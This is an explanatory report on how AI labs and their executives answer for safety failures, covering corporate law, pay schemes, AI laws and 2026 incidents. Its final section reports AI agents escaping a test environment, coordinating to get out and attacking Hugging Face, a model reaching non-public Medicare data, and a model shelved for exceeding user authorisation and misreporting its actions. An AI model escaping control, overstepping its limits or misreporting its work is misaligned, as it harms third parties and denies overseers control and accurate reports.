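Delaware judges have also been reluctant to use the oversight duty against executives who took a legal business risk that turned out badly. A lab's officers could therefore argue that releasing a model early was a commercial decision. They would have more difficulty if the release broke a law, or if safety was so central to the business that no honest manager could have ignored warnings about it. Boeing's shareholders made a similar argument over the 737 MAX, and in 2021 the court let their claim against the directors go ahead because the board had no regular procedure for hearing about the safety of its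 aircraft. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

A German board has much less freedom than a Delaware board to decide that suing a manager isn't worth the trouble. Germany's highest civil court decided in 1997 that a supervisory board must generally pursue a claim against a manager if the claim is likely to succeed. In both places, any money recovered goes to the company and not to the hospitals, which would have to sue the lab or its executives on other grounds.

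### Two security chiefs in court

Public authorities don't need a board's permission to sue or prosecute. They have brought two well-known American cases against heads of security.

In 2016 hackers copied data about 57 million users and drivers of Uber, the taxi app. Joe Sullivan, the chief security officer, arranged to pay them $100,000 and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American consumer protection agency, was then investigating an earlier breach at Uber, and Sullivan did not tell the agency about the new one. In 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the FTC and concealing a crime. A judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025. Prosecutors never charged the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, although Sullivan had told him about the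 breach.

Timothy Brown ran security at SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers used to get into American government agencies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors, sued him and the company in October 2023, claiming that they had misled investors about how good the company's security was. The SEC did not sue the chief executive. A judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025, ending Brown's two years as a defendant.

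In both cases, the authorities pursued the head of security but not the chief executive. Many security chiefs concluded that they were scapegoats. But Sullivan was in court for hiding a breach from investigators, and Brown for statements describing the company's defences, not for failing to keep hackers out. Kalanick's part was harder to prove, since approving a subordinate's plan leaves less evidence than carrying it out. The FTC has also acted against a chief executive. Its 2023 order against Drizly, an alcohol delivery company, named him personally and required him to set up a security programme at certain companies he might run later.

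A lab's head of security takes on the most legal risk when she hides an incident or signs a reassuring statement that she has reason to doubt, as Abarca did at TSB. If the chief executive asks her to do either, loyalty is a poor reason to agree, because the evidence will implicate her personally.

### Microsoft ties pay to security

Pay is a more practical way than litigation to make executives answer for each other's areas. Boards set pay every year and don't have to prove that anyone acted in bad faith, whereas courts act years later, if at all.

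In April 2024 a US government review board blamed Microsoft for a Chinese intrusion into officials' email, saying that the intrusion was preventable and the company's security culture was inadequate. A month later Microsoft said it would base part of its senior leadership team's pay on progress in security. Brad Smith, its president, told Congress that from July 2024 security would determine a third of the individual part of each leader's annual bonus. The scheme covered everyone on the team, including those who don't run security, such as the finance and marketing chiefs.

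Before the new scheme began, Satya Nadella, the chief executive, asked the board to reduce his bonus for the year to June 2024. He received $5.2 million, about half of what he would otherwise have got. The cut did not extend to his colleagues. Microsoft's 2025 proxy statement, which it sends to shareholders before their annual meeting, shows that three other executives' cash bonuses for the same year all rose by more than half. Nadella's total pay also rose, from $48.5 million to $79.1 million, because of his shares.

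The proxy statement also gives enough detail to work out how much security was worth in Nadella's pay the following year, the first under the new scheme.

| Part of Nadella's target pay, year to June 2025 | What it depended on | Value at target |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | Nothing further | $2.5m |
| Cash bonus, 70% | Revenue and operating income | $5.25m |
| Cash bonus, 10% | Security | $0.75m |
| Cash bonus, 10% | Products, customers and other stakeholders | $0.75m |
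| Cash bonus, 10% | Culture | $0.75m |
| Shares, 35% | Growth of Azure and other cloud services | $17.5m |
| Shares, 35% | Growth of the rest of Microsoft's cloud business | $17.5m |
| Shares, 15% | Growth of consumer services | $7.5m |
| Shares, 15% | Growth of Xbox content and services | $7.5m |

Security therefore accounted for about 1.3% of Nadella's $60 million target pay, a tenth as much as Xbox. That year Azure and the related services grew by 34.6%, about two percentage points less than the target, which cut the payout for that measure by about 14%. On a $50 million share award, that cut comes to roughly $2.5 million, more than three times what Nadella would have lost from his target pay if the board had given him nothing for security. An executive choosing between a delay for security and a few weeks of cloud sales would have had a clear financial reason to choose the sales.

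The board scored Nadella's security work at 140% out of a possible 200%, so this part of his bonus paid about $1.05 million. Its reasons included the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers working on security, progress in all six parts of the company's security programme, and help for more than 700 rural hospitals. These mostly measure effort, which depends less on luck than a count of breaches does. But outsiders can't check a score like this, and a board that has just approved such a large programme seems very unlikely to give it a low mark.

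For the other executives in the proxy statement, three categories, one of which was security, made up half of the cash bonus. If the three had equal weight, as they did for Nadella, security was worth about 17% of the bonus, or about $417,000 at target for Amy Hood, the finance chief. Her target share award was $19.5 million.

The board assessed each leader's own contribution to security, so everyone is judged on security but no one loses pay for a colleague's failure. In practice the results were nearly the same. Across security, products and culture, Hood, Smith and the head of the commercial business all got 156.67%, while the marketing chief got 140%. Microsoft does, however, reward its top executives collectively for growth. Their performance shares all depend on the same company-wide measures, which it says encourages "a unified and responsible approach" to its goals. Microsoft could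 add security to those measures if it wanted the executives to share the financial risk of security failures too.

Nadella also recommends the other executives' target pay to the board's compensation committee, which sets it. Those executives therefore have a reason not to annoy him, however much security counts in the pay formula.

Nadella's pay fell from about $96.5 million to $90.6 million in the year to June 2026. Multiplayer.it's *Il calo di Xbox frena il compenso di Satya Nadella* attributes the missed bonus to a fall in Xbox revenue, while every other part of the business met or beat its targets. It is unclear how the board scored security that year, or whether it changed security's weight.

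### Shared cuts and clawbacks

Microsoft can also recover pay under a policy that covers its whole senior leadership team and its chief accounting officer. If the company has to correct its accounts, the board's compensation committee may seek to recover incentive pay even from executives who did nothing wrong. The committee may also recover cash and shares awarded while an executive committed a significant legal or compliance violation, knew about one, or was wilfully blind to one.

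That last part resembles the German duty to watch colleagues. A head of sales who knew that another department was breaking the law and kept quiet could lose her bonus and shares. But the committee only "may" act, and the policy wouldn't cover a dangerous release that broke no law or rule. The head of product in the hospital case might therefore keep all bonus and shares.

The Australian airline Qantas imposed a simpler shared penalty after hackers stole personal data about 5.7 million customers through a call centre's computer system in July 2025. Its board cut the annual bonuses of the chief executive, Vanessa Hudson, and her whole executive team by 15 percentage points, which the chair described as shared accountability. Hudson lost about A$250,000. The board did not have to work out whose area the failure came from, and it acted within about two months, whereas the PRA took five years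 to fine Abarca.

The sum was small compared with Hudson's total pay for the year, which was still about A$6.3 million. The board also decided on it only after the breach, so an executive could not have known what a breach would cost her. A rule announced beforehand would do more to change behaviour, and a board could discourage the team from hiding a breach by taking much more pay from anyone who hid one.

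### Do AI labs tie pay to safety?

No AI lab is known to have disclosed tying a set share of its executives' pay to the safety of its models. Microsoft, which also develops AI, comes closest. Its proxy statement lists work on responsible AI among the achievements of Nadella and Smith but gives it no separate weight, and the company's security measure covers its products in general.

Anthropic's stated public purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity, but it is not established whether its executives' bonuses depend at all on that purpose. OpenAI is a private company and does not have to publish its executives' pay. Alphabet and Meta publish executive pay every year, but it is not established that either company ties any of it to the safety of AI models.

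A safety bonus might make little difference to the people at the top of AI labs. If a founder owned 1% of a lab worth $1.5 trillion, the stake would be worth $15 billion, and a 1% rise in the share price after a successful launch would add $150 million to it. No board is going to offer a comparable bonus. A bonus could matter more to salaried executives who joined later and own less, but many of them also receive most of their pay in shares.

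A lab that wanted pay to affect its leaders' decisions would have to put some of those shares at risk. For example, it could withhold part of each executive's award for five years and let the board's safety committee cancel some of every executive's withheld shares if the lab released a model without the safeguards its own framework required. An executive who had objected in writing before the release could keep hers. In the hospital case, the head of security would keep her shares, and the head of revenue would have had reason to find out in February whether the account checks worked. Founders who own their shares outright would have to agree to such a rule, and they have little reason to unless investors or regulators insist.

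## What do AI laws, codes and proposals ask of named executives?

None of the main AI laws requires a lab to put its executives' shares at risk. Regulators can fine the lab but not the executive who released the model, and the lab mostly decides which executive is responsible for what. A voluntary European code has the most detailed rules about executives. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 mentions a team, an auditor and a board committee, but no executive.

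### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. Independent experts drafted a voluntary code of practice to help them comply. A lab can rely on the code's safety and security chapter to meet the Act's rules on "systemic risks", meaning large-scale dangers from the most advanced models (European Commission, 2025). It can also show compliance in another way (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

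Labs that sign the chapter, which is online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commit themselves to defining four responsibilities.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who should hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the lab manages risk | A board committee or another independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | Executives who run the work that creates the risks, such as the heads of research and product |
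| Support and monitoring | Assessing risks, and helping and checking the owners | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who doesn't run research or product |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether the arrangements are adequate | Someone such as the head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate |

This is close to the three lines model. In the hospital case, the head of product would own the risk from the release he wanted to ship on time, so he couldn't treat the account checks as the security head's problem. Another executive would monitor how he managed that risk. But the commitment doesn't give that executive a veto, so the head of product could still keep the release date.

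The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, will presume that a signatory complies if it divides responsibility this way, but the signatory may choose another arrangement that suits its structure. It has to describe its choice in its safety framework and notify the AI Office of the framework.

OpenAI's published structure doesn't clearly match the recommended division. Chen and Glaese run research, so they could own risks but couldn't monitor the other risk owners. Jain might be free of that conflict, but she reports to Altman through two other executives, and under the code the monitor should be part of the company's management body. It is unclear which executives count as part of that body. The code defines it as an organ appointed under national law, which in an American company would normally mean the board, but one of the code's examples of a suitable monitor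 is a vice president. At Anthropic, Kaplan couldn't be the monitor either if he still leads the development of the main models.

Under the code, management bodies must also monitor whether the people with these responsibilities get enough staff, money, information and computing power. A team like Superalignment, which never received the computing power OpenAI promised it, could cite this commitment.

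OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which includes the rules on responsibility. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty.

The binding duties are in the AI Act, so the Commission can't fine a lab just for breaking the code. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce those duties by demanding information, examining models and ordering recalls. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a lab with sales of €50 billion, the limit would be €1.5 billion. The company pays the whole fine, and an executive who neglected her part loses nothing unless her employer punishes her, though a large enough fine might well persuade it to.

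### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) compares it with the later laws in New York and Illinois. Under all three laws, a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state.

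SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover its internal governance practices. A lab can meet this requirement by describing a committee, without naming anyone or giving any executive a particular duty. OpenAI's framework for California and the EU similarly assigns compliance to two companies. California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. A large developer has annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty is less than 0.2% of that revenue.

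SB 53 may affect executives more through its rules on whistleblowers. Large developers must give staff who deal with serious safety risks a way to report dangers anonymously. At least once a quarter, they must share these reports with their officers and directors, except any officer or director whom the report accuses. An officer who has received such a report can't easily claim ignorance later. This could matter in a Delaware lawsuit, where a shareholder has to show that the officer knew about a red flag.

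California's legislature had earlier tried to make named people responsible. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a lab to designate senior staff responsible for compliance and to have its chief technology officer, or someone more senior, sign a yearly statement of compliance. Like Abarca at TSB, that executive would have had a strong personal reason to ask for evidence before signing.

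### New York's RAISE Act

The original version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also required labs to designate senior personnel to ensure compliance, according to the National Law Review. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but had already agreed on changes with the legislature. She complained that the bill's obligations were broad and not specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

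The amendment to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repealed the original article and replaced it with a new one. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that labs had to designate the senior staff in a "safety and security protocol", which a framework like California's has replaced. The duty to designate anyone therefore seems to have disappeared, though some form of it may survive elsewhere in the new article.

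The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer it and share enforcement with the attorney general, according to Davis Polk.

This choice of regulator could bring back named executives, because the department has broad power to make rules under the Act. It already requires the banks and insurers it supervises to have a chief information security officer. That officer and the company's highest-ranking executive must sign a yearly statement about cybersecurity. The department could try to require something similar from labs, although the labs might argue in court that the legislature deliberately removed the duty to designate people.

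### Audits in Illinois

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which became law in July 2026, brings senior staff back into the law indirectly. The Act closely follows the definitions and structure of the other two laws but adds an audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complies with the Act's section on frameworks.

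The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to assess the lab's internal controls in detail, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". The section on frameworks doesn't require a lab to designate anyone, but an auditor who found nobody responsible would presumably have to report it. "Empowerment" may be the more useful word, because the auditor could ask whether the executive responsible for account checks has any say over release dates, which she did not have in the hospital case.

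The auditor and the lab may not have a financial interest in each other, and the lab can't make the fee depend on the result. The lead auditor must sign the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the lab has to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The lab decides what to redact, on limited grounds such as trade secrets and security. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. A lab would find it hard to justify cutting criticism of an executive on those grounds, but outsiders might never know if it did.

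A more serious weakness is that the lab writes the framework. If the framework lets the head of sales approve releases, the auditor can recommend a change but can't order one. Publication gives investors and reporters a chance to object, which may be the most effective part of the Act. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and the maximum penalties are the same as in New York, according to Latham & Watkins.

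The laws also cover fewer harms than their titles suggest. In Illinois, a catastrophic risk must involve the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, escaped the control of its developer or user, or acted "with no meaningful human oversight" in a cyberattack or another serious crime. In the hospital case, a criminal group directed the model, so the break-ins might not count as a catastrophic risk even if more than 50 patients had died, unless the group had left the model to work largely by itself.

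### A federal bill

Congress may override the state laws. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that six House members, from both parties, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 and that the House referred it to two committees. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a large lab to publish a framework that covers internal governance and to have an independent auditor check its compliance every year.

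According to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would also require the very largest labs to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess their safeguards and governance continuously. The penalty would be up to $1 million per violation per day, so a month-long breach could cost $30 million. The bill also covers help with making cyber weapons that isn't publicly available elsewhere, so it might apply to a disaster like the hospital break-ins if it were large enough.

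The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Violating the suspension would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime. An executive who knowingly kept a suspended model running might face prosecution, but it is unclear whether the crime would apply to individuals as well as to the company.

The bill would stop states from imposing their own new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. Its sponsors are targeting the laws in California, New York and Illinois. If it passes, Illinois auditors might never assess whether senior staff have enough power. The outside organisations that assess governance could do so instead, but only at the largest labs.

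### The White House accord

Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Brockman, who was in charge of OpenAI's products and sales, was the only one who didn't run his company.

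Under the accord, companies should have four layers of safeguards. The first is internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that stop the models from hacking into other systems. The second is an internal team that checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. The third is an independent external auditor or evaluator that also assesses the controls. The fourth is an independent board committee that oversees the other three, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

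The accord names a body for every layer except the internal controls, but it doesn't name an executive for any layer. A lab could therefore keep its promise while putting the checking team under the head of research, whose controls the team checks. The European code's recommended division of responsibilities rules this out, because the executive in charge of monitoring can't also run research. The accord also doesn't specify which executive must fix a problem when the committee learns of one.

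No signatory is known to have changed its organisation because of the accord. Some already had parts of what it describes. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a board safety committee with no company executives on it, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that many developers already had internal safety teams. A committee at Meta or xAI would find it harder to be independent, because Zuckerberg and Musk have so much power over who sits on their boards.

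Each company can also interpret the external audit in its own way. According to Business Standard, the accord includes no common testing method or government-appointed auditor. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Crowell & Moring warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

The accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks it. Trump called it "morally binding", and the text suggests only that it may make sense to turn the measures into law over time. A lab that publicly claimed to follow the accord while ignoring it might still face claims from investors or customers that it misled them.

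| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it requires about executives | What can follow from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Companies that sign | Defined responsibilities, with recommended holders | A fine on the company if it also breaks the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | The company | A description of internal governance | Up to $1m |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | The company | Apparently no longer a duty to designate anyone | Up to $1m, then $3m |
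| Illinois' SB 315, with audits from 2028 | The company | An audit of whether it has designated and empowered senior staff | Up to $1m, then $3m |
| White House accord | The six companies, but not legally | Nothing | No penalty |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | The company | A description of internal governance, with outside assessment at the largest labs | Up to $1m a day; up to $10m a day for breaking an emergency order, and a crime if wilful |

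### Chief risk officers and internal auditors

Researchers have proposed more precise roles than most lawmakers have. Schuett's three lines proposal of 2022 included a chief risk officer and an internal audit team, and he argued more fully for the audit team in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). He thinks auditors could find weak practices, give the board a more accurate idea of the risks, and act as a contact for whistleblowers. In the hospital case, an auditor who looked at the release process in January might have noticed that the person responsible for the schedule could overrule a security objection.

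Schuett concedes that senior management can capture internal auditors. The auditors work in the same building, and the chief executive can make their jobs unpleasant even if they formally report to the board. Letting the board appoint and pay them would help, and so would having external auditors check their work. Another concern is that few auditors understand advanced models. But some failures take little technical knowledge to spot. Most auditors could have seen what was wrong with the letter that Abarca relied on at TSB.

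Some experts support these roles. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 experts from labs, universities and civil society to rate 50 statements about what leading labs should do, and 51 replied. On average, respondents agreed with every statement, including those in favour of a chief risk officer and an internal audit team.

The survey is less informative than it sounds. The experts didn't have to choose between a chief risk officer and, for example, more safety researchers, and the 41 people who didn't reply may have been less supportive. But respondents who worked at labs agreed with the statements more on average than those from universities or civil society, so the support didn't come only from people the rules wouldn't affect.

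A chief risk officer could also make the heads of research and product less careful, because they might see risk as that officer's job. Schuett's division of duties guards against this by leaving final responsibility for the risks with those two heads. The bank studies suggest that the officer also needs real power.

### An owner for each risk

SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates labs' risk management, wants each important risk to have a named owner. Its paper *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos and colleagues, 2025) adapts methods from older industries. A lab would also decide in advance what level of safeguards to require for given measurements of a model's abilities.

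For example, a lab might decide that once a model passes a certain hacking test, the lab's account checks must stop 95% of known criminals in trials. The board could then judge the owner of that risk by whether the checks met that target, before anyone attacked a hospital.

The main difficulty is that dangers can overlap. A model might both deceive its testers and be good at hacking, so that the owners of those two risks each expect the other to act. SaferAI's approach partly addresses this by assigning other people to challenge the owners and audit their work. But a lab would still need to make someone responsible for looking for risks that aren't on its list.

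### A senior managers regime for AI

A more ambitious idea is to copy Britain's regime for senior bankers, which puts their responsibilities in writing and can penalise them personally. No country is known to have done this for AI labs. The British regime already covers bank managers who use AI, and in January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee called on the Financial Conduct Authority to explain what it expects from senior managers when AI harms customers. A bank's head of technology could therefore have to account for a faulty model, while executives at the company that built and sold it would have no equivalent duty.

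The best argument against extending the regime to labs is that nobody has settled what counts as "reasonable steps" at a lab. The PRA could compare Abarca's conduct with established rules on outsourcing. A regulator would find it much harder to decide whether a head of safety should have tested a new kind of model for three weeks or for ten, and might punish someone for bad luck. However, much of what goes wrong at a lab is likely to be ordinary management failure. A regulator wouldn't need a theory of AI risk to ask why the head of product shipped account checks that hadn't passed their tests. It could also start by checking whether each executive did what the lab's own safety framework required.

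Jurisdiction is another problem. A British regulator could approve the managers of a lab's London office, but the people who decide on releases mostly work in California. A lab could appoint a British manager with a senior title but no influence over models. The regulator could insist on naming the person who actually decides on releases, but it might struggle to collect a fine from someone who never comes to Britain.

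Britain's Online Safety Act offers a narrower model. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can require a company to name a senior manager responsible for answering its demand for information. The manager commits a crime if the company fails to comply and she did not take all reasonable steps to prevent the failure. A similar law for AI would not require regulators to judge anyone's safety decisions, and most executives would know what an honest answer involves. It would also give the head of security a good reason to refuse if her chief executive asked her to tell a regulator that untested account checks worked.

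## Who answered for the AI agent incidents of 2026?

AI labs had no obvious equivalent of that manager in 2026, when AI agents broke into other organisations' computers during tests. The labs mostly chose who would explain the incidents, and when. Outsiders can usually find out who gave the explanations, but they will find it much harder to learn which executives knew about an incident, which of them decided what to do, and whether anyone senior lost pay or a job over it.

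### The breach of Hugging Face

In July OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part, according to a California state complaint summarised in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July. Hugging Face had already announced the breach, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by people who help AI whistleblowers.

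Not For Private Gain lists several decisions that OpenAI's staff had made by then: how to test a model with unknown abilities, whether and how to supervise it, what to do when they discovered the models were working together to get out, and how soon to restart after a partial repair. Chen, Glaese, Jain or whoever was in charge of security might have made any of these decisions, but it is unclear who did. OpenAI had also just reorganised its safety teams. News of Heidecke's exit came out 11 days before OpenAI announced the breach, so he probably didn't leave because of it, but Jain had barely started as his replacement.

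OpenAI called its agents' attack on Hugging Face a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed", according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, said the attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. Both descriptions could be true, since somebody at OpenAI approved the test even though nobody there told the agents to attack. Thompson's advice to describe the outcome narrowly is useful here, because only a few people could have approved that environment.

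OpenAI let outsiders investigate. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and a researcher from another non-profit were initially given two days on site, later extended to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Their August report still alarmed many people in the field. But six days is a short time to explain how the agents went wrong or to determine which executive should have stopped them, and these are separate tasks.

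### California sues the company

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that before the Hugging Face attack, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The company replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major lab has identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

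The named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it controls. This is what Bovens calls corporate accountability. The complaint also lists 100 unnamed defendants, so Bonta could add executives later. For now, he blames "an internal culture at OpenAI" that puts growth and speed ahead of safety.

Bonta wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation he can prove. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000. OpenAI has been spending more than twice that every day to search its records for further incidents. Bonta also wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Those remedies could cost the company much more, but executives wouldn't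 personally pay for any of this. The lawsuit may do more for individual accountability by forcing OpenAI to hand over documents that could show who approved the tests and who saw the warnings.

### An apology in Sydney

On 18 June an unreleased OpenAI model gained access to non-public statistics on a website of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address. Some people at OpenAI therefore knew for at least ten days, and possibly almost six weeks, before they told the government.

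Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, flew to Sydney and apologised to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. Altman declined to appear. Kwon said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and that it had learned to tell people sooner, even with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent its email.

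This was a real explanation to people who could ask questions. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, passed judgement, calling the incident "utterly unacceptable". The committee can't dismiss Kwon or cut his bonus, but it can press the government, which is considering whether to make reporting such incidents mandatory and whether OpenAI broke the law.

But Kwon may not have been the right person to question. If his job includes dealing with governments, he was partly responsible for explaining the late notice. He did not run research or safety, though, and the executives who did would know more about why a model under evaluation could reach a government website. It is unclear who decided to wait until September. The Australians had to question whomever OpenAI sent, whereas a British bank regulator could have looked up who was responsible for reporting incidents, as the PRA did with Abarca's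 outsourcing duties at TSB.

Anthropic sent Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, to the same inquiry. Its agents have also broken into other organisations' websites, but Orr said the company had found no cases involving Australian government sites. Orr presumably knew more about safeguards than a chief strategy officer would, although he had less authority over the rest of the company. It is unclear which Anthropic executive was responsible for the tests that went wrong, or whether any executive faced consequences.

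### Who paid for the incidents?

After the incidents, OpenAI paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a "security sprint" and assigned the engineers to secure its systems, Brockman said, according to Business Today. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that the share of its computing power that OpenAI uses to make models behave as intended had risen substantially, to a "low double-digit percentage". The company was using about 7,000 specialised chips to review old records and had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents.

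These measures probably did more for safety than dismissing one executive would have. They are also expensive, but the company paid for them, and the engineers who had to drop their projects had mostly done nothing wrong. Brockman, as head of product, presumably had to accept delays in his own area, which is the nearest thing to a penalty for a named executive in OpenAI's public account. But those delays resulted from the repair, and he would have faced them even if he had no part in causing the problem.

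It is not publicly known whether OpenAI cut any executive's bonus or removed anyone over the incidents. It may have done so privately, since it doesn't publish its executives' pay. Private penalties can make the executives who hear about them more careful, but they do little to reassure outsiders. Qantas announced its bonus cuts publicly, and an AI lab could do the same.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

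On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised or for telling them accurately what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

The decision had a commercial cost. The model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek account of a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI announced the decision a day before its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new models. OpenAI gave up its release date, unlike the lab in the hospital case, which kept its date despite the safety problem.

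It is unclear who made the decision. Published accounts attribute it to "the company" or to OpenAI, and Jain explained it without saying that she made it. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a designee would make it. But the framework may not have applied, because it does not cover dishonesty and overstepping, the problems Jain described. In that case the question would have gone up the ordinary reporting lines, where Chen and Brockman could have agreed on it or Altman could have settled it. Perhaps nobody argued for release, which would make this a less impressive victory for the safety team.

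It was also not hard to cancel a release in September. Altman had just endorsed calls to slow down, and the news from Australia was only days old. OpenAI had added two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before and said more were coming soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. A better test would be whether OpenAI would cancel a flagship model with no substitute, in a quiet month when a rival was about to launch.

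Not knowing who made a decision is a problem even when the decision was good, because a board that wants executives to stop unsafe releases should know whom to reward. Brockman deserves some credit if he gave up a product he wanted, but if Altman overruled him, the credit belongs to Altman and whoever persuaded Altman.

Jain also said that OpenAI has "an extremely high bar" for releasing models to users. But the Medicare access and the attack on Hugging Face both happened during testing, so a veto over releases would have prevented neither. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development only for models that reach its "Critical" level. Someone therefore needs to be accountable for the decision to start a risky test as much as for the decision to release a model, and it is unclear who that is at OpenAI.

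### Three researchers lose their jobs

On 1 October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. None was an executive. Korbak had been METR's technical contact in the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also been involved in it, so both were among the people best placed to tell directors how the company had handled it.

OpenAI's security team suspected three of the company's researchers of leaking details of its models' internal designs to an outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. Investigators asked them to unlock their personal phones, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report. Some of them had set their messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI called all three into separate meetings at the same hour and fired them.

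OpenAI's research leaders defended the decision in a statement on 9 October, quoted by Financial Express. They wrote that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. They denied that raising safety concerns had played any part in the decision, and said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising them.

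In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking and say that their contacts with outsiders were part of their jobs. Korbak says he tried to follow rules that OpenAI was still writing during the investigation. Balesni was working on an agreement between labs to keep models' written reasoning readable, so that people can monitor what the models are doing. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything and kept his superiors informed. Wang still had access to an executive's email through earlier recruiting work. She says she had asked the IT department to remove that access, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported this within minutes.

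OpenAI told the Journal it had no problem with Wang's access itself. It said it had not approved the use of the messaging app Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to reporters.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI has published no evidence, which may be fair to the people concerned but leaves its claim of a larger breach untested. The researchers have reputations to defend. Any lab would want to protect its designs, and Anthropic also keeps the architecture of its models from outside assessors. But if the rules about talking to METR were changing from week to week, it was partly the executives' job to write them down before punishing anybody for breaking them.

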